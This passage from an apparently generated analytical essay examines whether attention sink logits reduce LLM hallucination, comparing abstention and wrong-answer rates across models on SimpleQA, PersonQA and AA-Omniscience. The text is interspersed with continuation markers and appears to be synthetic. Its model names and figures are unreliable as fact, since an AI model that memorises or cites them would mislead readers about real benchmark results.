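| PersonQA, gpt-oss-20b | 15.5% | 53.2% | 31.3% | 63% |
| PersonQA, o4-mini | 35.6% | 36.1% | 28.3% | 56% |

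On SimpleQA, gpt-oss-120b answered 16.8% of the questions correctly and 78.2% incorrectly, and declined the remaining 5.0%. Of the questions it did not answer correctly, it gave a wrong answer to 94% instead of declining.

The heads of gpt-oss-20b put a third to a half of their attention on no token, yet the model declined to answer only 2% of SimpleQA questions. This is strong evidence that silent heads are not sufficient for honest answers.

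The same model declined almost a third of the PersonQA questions. Its heads have the same design in both tests, so the difference must come from the questions and from how the model learned to respond to them. PersonQA may more often name someone the model does not recognise, and unfamiliar names led models to decline in the experiments by Ferrando and colleagues and by Anthropic. A SimpleQA question may instead ask for an obscure detail about something familiar.

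On SimpleQA, gpt-oss-120b declined to answer slightly more often than o4-mini, and with 4,000 questions the gap is too large to be chance. On PersonQA, it declined less often. OpenAI has not published o4-mini's attention design, so we don't know whether it lacks the sink logits that gpt-oss-120b has.

OpenAI attributes the poorer results of gpt-oss to size, since smaller models have less knowledge and tend to hallucinate more. That tendency is partly due to how OpenAI defines the hallucination rate. It counts wrong answers as a share of all questions, so a model with less knowledge has more questions to get wrong. By this definition, the 20B model has a higher hallucination rate on PersonQA than the 120B model, 53% against 49%. The 20B model answered fewer questions correctly, but it was more likely to abstain on the rest, giving wrong answers to 63% of them, against 70% for the 120B model.

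### Sink logits and sliding windows

Developers who have since adopted sink logits give reasons that have little to do with honesty. In a layer with a 128-token window, most tokens in a long text are too far from the first token to use it as a sink, as Zhang and colleagues found in Gemma 4. A phantom key avoids this problem because every position can attend to it.

Xiaomi's *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026) describes a model that mixes windowed and global attention, with a sink logit adopted from gpt-oss. It reports that sink logits greatly improved models of this kind, which then matched or surpassed models with global attention in every layer. In *InfiX-V1* (2026), where one full-attention layer follows every three windowed ones, performance still fell with sink logits until the developers gave the windowed layers more key and value heads.

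*MiniMax Sparse Attention* (2026) reports a trial of the same mechanism. The phantom key took over most of the sink's attention in some heads, but in others the first token remained the main sink. Perplexity did not clearly or consistently improve, and the developers left sink logits out of the final design. Many heads in the MiniMax models could still reach the start of the text, which may explain why a phantom key helped less than it did in models with short windows.

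These mixed results fit Sun and colleagues' view that ordinary sinks already substitute adequately for a built-in mechanism. A phantom key seems most useful where a head cannot attend to the ordinary sink. The developers judged it by general performance, so their comparisons do not show whether it changed how often the models confabulated.

Artificial Analysis (2026), which runs AA-Omniscience, reported a 48% hallucination rate for MiMo-V2-Flash, meaning that the model gave wrong answers to 48% of the questions it did not answer correctly. This is about half the rate of gpt-oss-120b on SimpleQA, though both models have a sink logit in each head. The gap may partly reflect the tests, because AA-Omniscience has different questions and models taking it are told that declining is better than being wrong.

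A better comparison is with Xiaomi's later models on the same test. MiMo-V2-Pro had a hallucination rate of 30%, and MiMo-V2.5-Pro had the third-lowest rate, 25%, on Jackson and colleagues' leaderboard in April 2026. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), the October report on a further model, describes the same general mix of windowed and global layers. Sink logits don't account for the improvement, whether or not the Pro models kept them. If they did, models with the same mechanism can differ by 23 percentage points. If they didn't, the rate nearly halved without sink logits.

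### The same architecture with fewer wrong answers

The clearest comparison of released models is between two versions of DeepSeek V4 Flash. DeepSeek released the first in April 2026 and announced the second in July. According to Artificial Analysis (2026), the two have the same architecture and number of parameters. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes an attention design that compresses groups of earlier tokens into single entries and lets each token attend to only some of those entries.

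Both versions answered 37% of the AA-Omniscience questions correctly. The April version gave wrong answers to 96% of the rest, as reported in Artificial Analysis' *DeepSeek is back among the leading open weights models* (2026), and the July version to 84%, so wrong answers fell from about 60% to 53% of all questions. The design of the heads did not change, so whether or not they could already contribute nothing, the fall must have come from something else, most likely further training. That training could have changed how the heads behave, but it did not give them a new way to contribute nothing.

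The next table adds three pairs of models, each pair from one developer. All the results come from the original 6,000 questions, before a revision in October 2026 removed some that had become too easy. Wrong answers as a share of all questions are calculated from the other two figures.

| Earlier and later model | Total parameters | Right | Wrong, share of all questions | Wrong, share of questions not answered correctly |
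|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash, April and July 2026 | 284B, unchanged | 37% → 37% | 60% → 53% | 96% → 84% |
| GLM-5.1 and GLM-5.2 | 744B, unchanged | 24% → 25% | 22% → 21% | 29% → 28% |
| Kimi K2.6 and Kimi K3 | 1T → 2.8T | 33% → 46% | 26% → 28% | 39% → 51% |
| Qwen3-235B and Qwen3.5-397B | 235B → 397B | 22% → 30% | 70% → 62% | 90% → 88% |

Artificial Analysis' *GLM-5.2 is the new leading open weights model* (2026) reports the results for Z.ai's two models. GLM-5.2 tried to answer only 47% of the questions. Alibaba's Qwen3.5, covered in Artificial Analysis' *Qwen3.5-397B-A17B* (2026), answered 30% of the questions correctly, compared with 25% for GLM-5.2, but gave about three times as many wrong answers. GLM-5.2 and Qwen3.5 evidently differ far more in how often they guess than in how much they know.

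Moonshot AI's Kimi models show why the choice of denominator still matters. The hallucination rate rose from 39% for K2.6 to 51% for K3, which Artificial Analysis (2026) describes as a regression. But in every hundred questions, K3 gave 13 more right answers and only one or two more wrong ones. The rate rose mainly because K3 replaced refusals with right answers, which the denominator excludes.

Several things also changed at once in K3. *Kimi K3 Reveals How a Giant Frontier AI Model Works* mentions 2.8 trillion parameters and a type of layer called Kimi Delta Attention. Any of these changes, or the new training, could have made the model more likely to answer, so the rise in its hallucination rate is almost no evidence about the effect of its attention design.

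### Two OpenAI models with similar knowledge

The largest difference in willingness to decline is between two closed models. On SimpleQA, Kalai and colleagues compared o4-mini with the newer gpt-5-thinking-mini.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined | Wrong, as a share of questions not answered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% | 99% |
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% | 33% |

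The newer model, gpt-5-thinking-mini, declined about half the questions, but its accuracy was only two percentage points lower than o4-mini's. If o4-mini had declined the same number at random, its accuracy would have fallen to about 12%. So gpt-5-thinking-mini mostly declined questions it would otherwise have got wrong, which requires some internal signal of what it knows. When it did answer, it was right 46% of the time, compared with 24% for o4-mini.

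The comparison doesn't show what caused this difference. OpenAI has not published either model's attention design, so gpt-5-thinking-mini could have sink logits or gates that o4-mini lacks. But gpt-oss-120b has sink logits and declined only 5% of the questions on the same test, so even if gpt-5-thinking-mini has them too, something else must account for most of its refusals.

### Other differences between released models

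Size is the most obvious other difference, but its effect is not simple. DeepSeek V4 Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters, nearly six times as many as V4 Flash, but its hallucination rate in April was 94%, compared with 96% for V4 Flash. Kimi K2.6 and K2.5 have the same number of parameters, according to Artificial Analysis (2026), but K2.6 had a main AA-Omniscience score (right answers minus wrong ones) of 6, compared with −11 for K2.5.

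A very small model can also have a very low rate. MiniCPM5-1B, which has about a billion parameters, had the lowest rate on Jackson and colleagues' leaderboard in September 2026, at 1%. Kalai and colleagues point out that knowing its limits can be easier for a small model. A model that has learned no Māori can decline every question in Māori, but one that has learned a little must judge each question separately.

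Training data affects which facts a model has to guess at. The gpt-oss data emphasised science, mathematics and programming alongside general knowledge, and none of it is more recent than June 2024. Later training affects what the model does when it lacks a fact. OpenAI trained gpt-oss to look things up with a browser but tested it on SimpleQA and PersonQA without one. A model that has learned to rely on searching might behave differently without a browser, although the model card includes no test of this.

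The amount of reasoning before an answer also matters. Users of gpt-oss can set the reasoning level to low, medium or high, which changes the model's behaviour without changing its parameters. On the AIME 2024 mathematics competition, the accuracy of gpt-oss-120b rose from 56% at the low level to 96% at the high level. Reasoning can't supply a birthday that the model never learned, but it might help the model detect its own uncertainty, or lead it to produce a guess. Published comparisons often test one model at its highest level and another at a different level.

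Some leaderboard entries cover more than one model. The September leaderboard lists Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 with "Opus 4.8 Fallback", which means a second model can take over some requests. A score for such a system can't be traced to one set of attention heads.

The best recent results are for models whose designs are not public. On the revised test, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026) gives Google's Gemini 4 Argon a hallucination rate of 4% and Gemini 4 Carbon a rate of 11%. Carbon also had the highest overall score, 54, which implies that it answered about 59% of the questions correctly and about 5% incorrectly. A model can evidently answer many questions correctly and still decline most of the rest. Nobody outside Google can say whether these models' heads have a built-in way to contribute nothing, because no description of the heads is public.

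### Why a small effect could remain hidden

gpt-oss is a counterexample to the claim that silent heads are sufficient, but it does not show that sink logits have no effect. Without them, gpt-oss-120b might have declined 3% of SimpleQA questions, for example, instead of 5%. Finding out would require a version of the model trained without sink logits, and OpenAI has not released one.

Comparing more released models would not help much. The eight hallucination rates in the table of paired models have a standard deviation of about 29 percentage points. With that much variation, a study would need more than 500 models with sink logits and as many without to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of five percentage points. That figure also assumes developers chose their attention designs at random. A company that adopts sink logits probably differs from others in its data and later training.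 A larger sample would not remove the bias this causes.

Comparing two matched models would take far fewer tests. If each answered a third of the 6,000 AA-Omniscience questions correctly, about 4,000 would remain for measuring its hallucination rate, and the standard error of the difference between the two rates would be about one percentage point. Variation between training runs would add to this error, so the experiment would need several pairs of models, but not hundreds.
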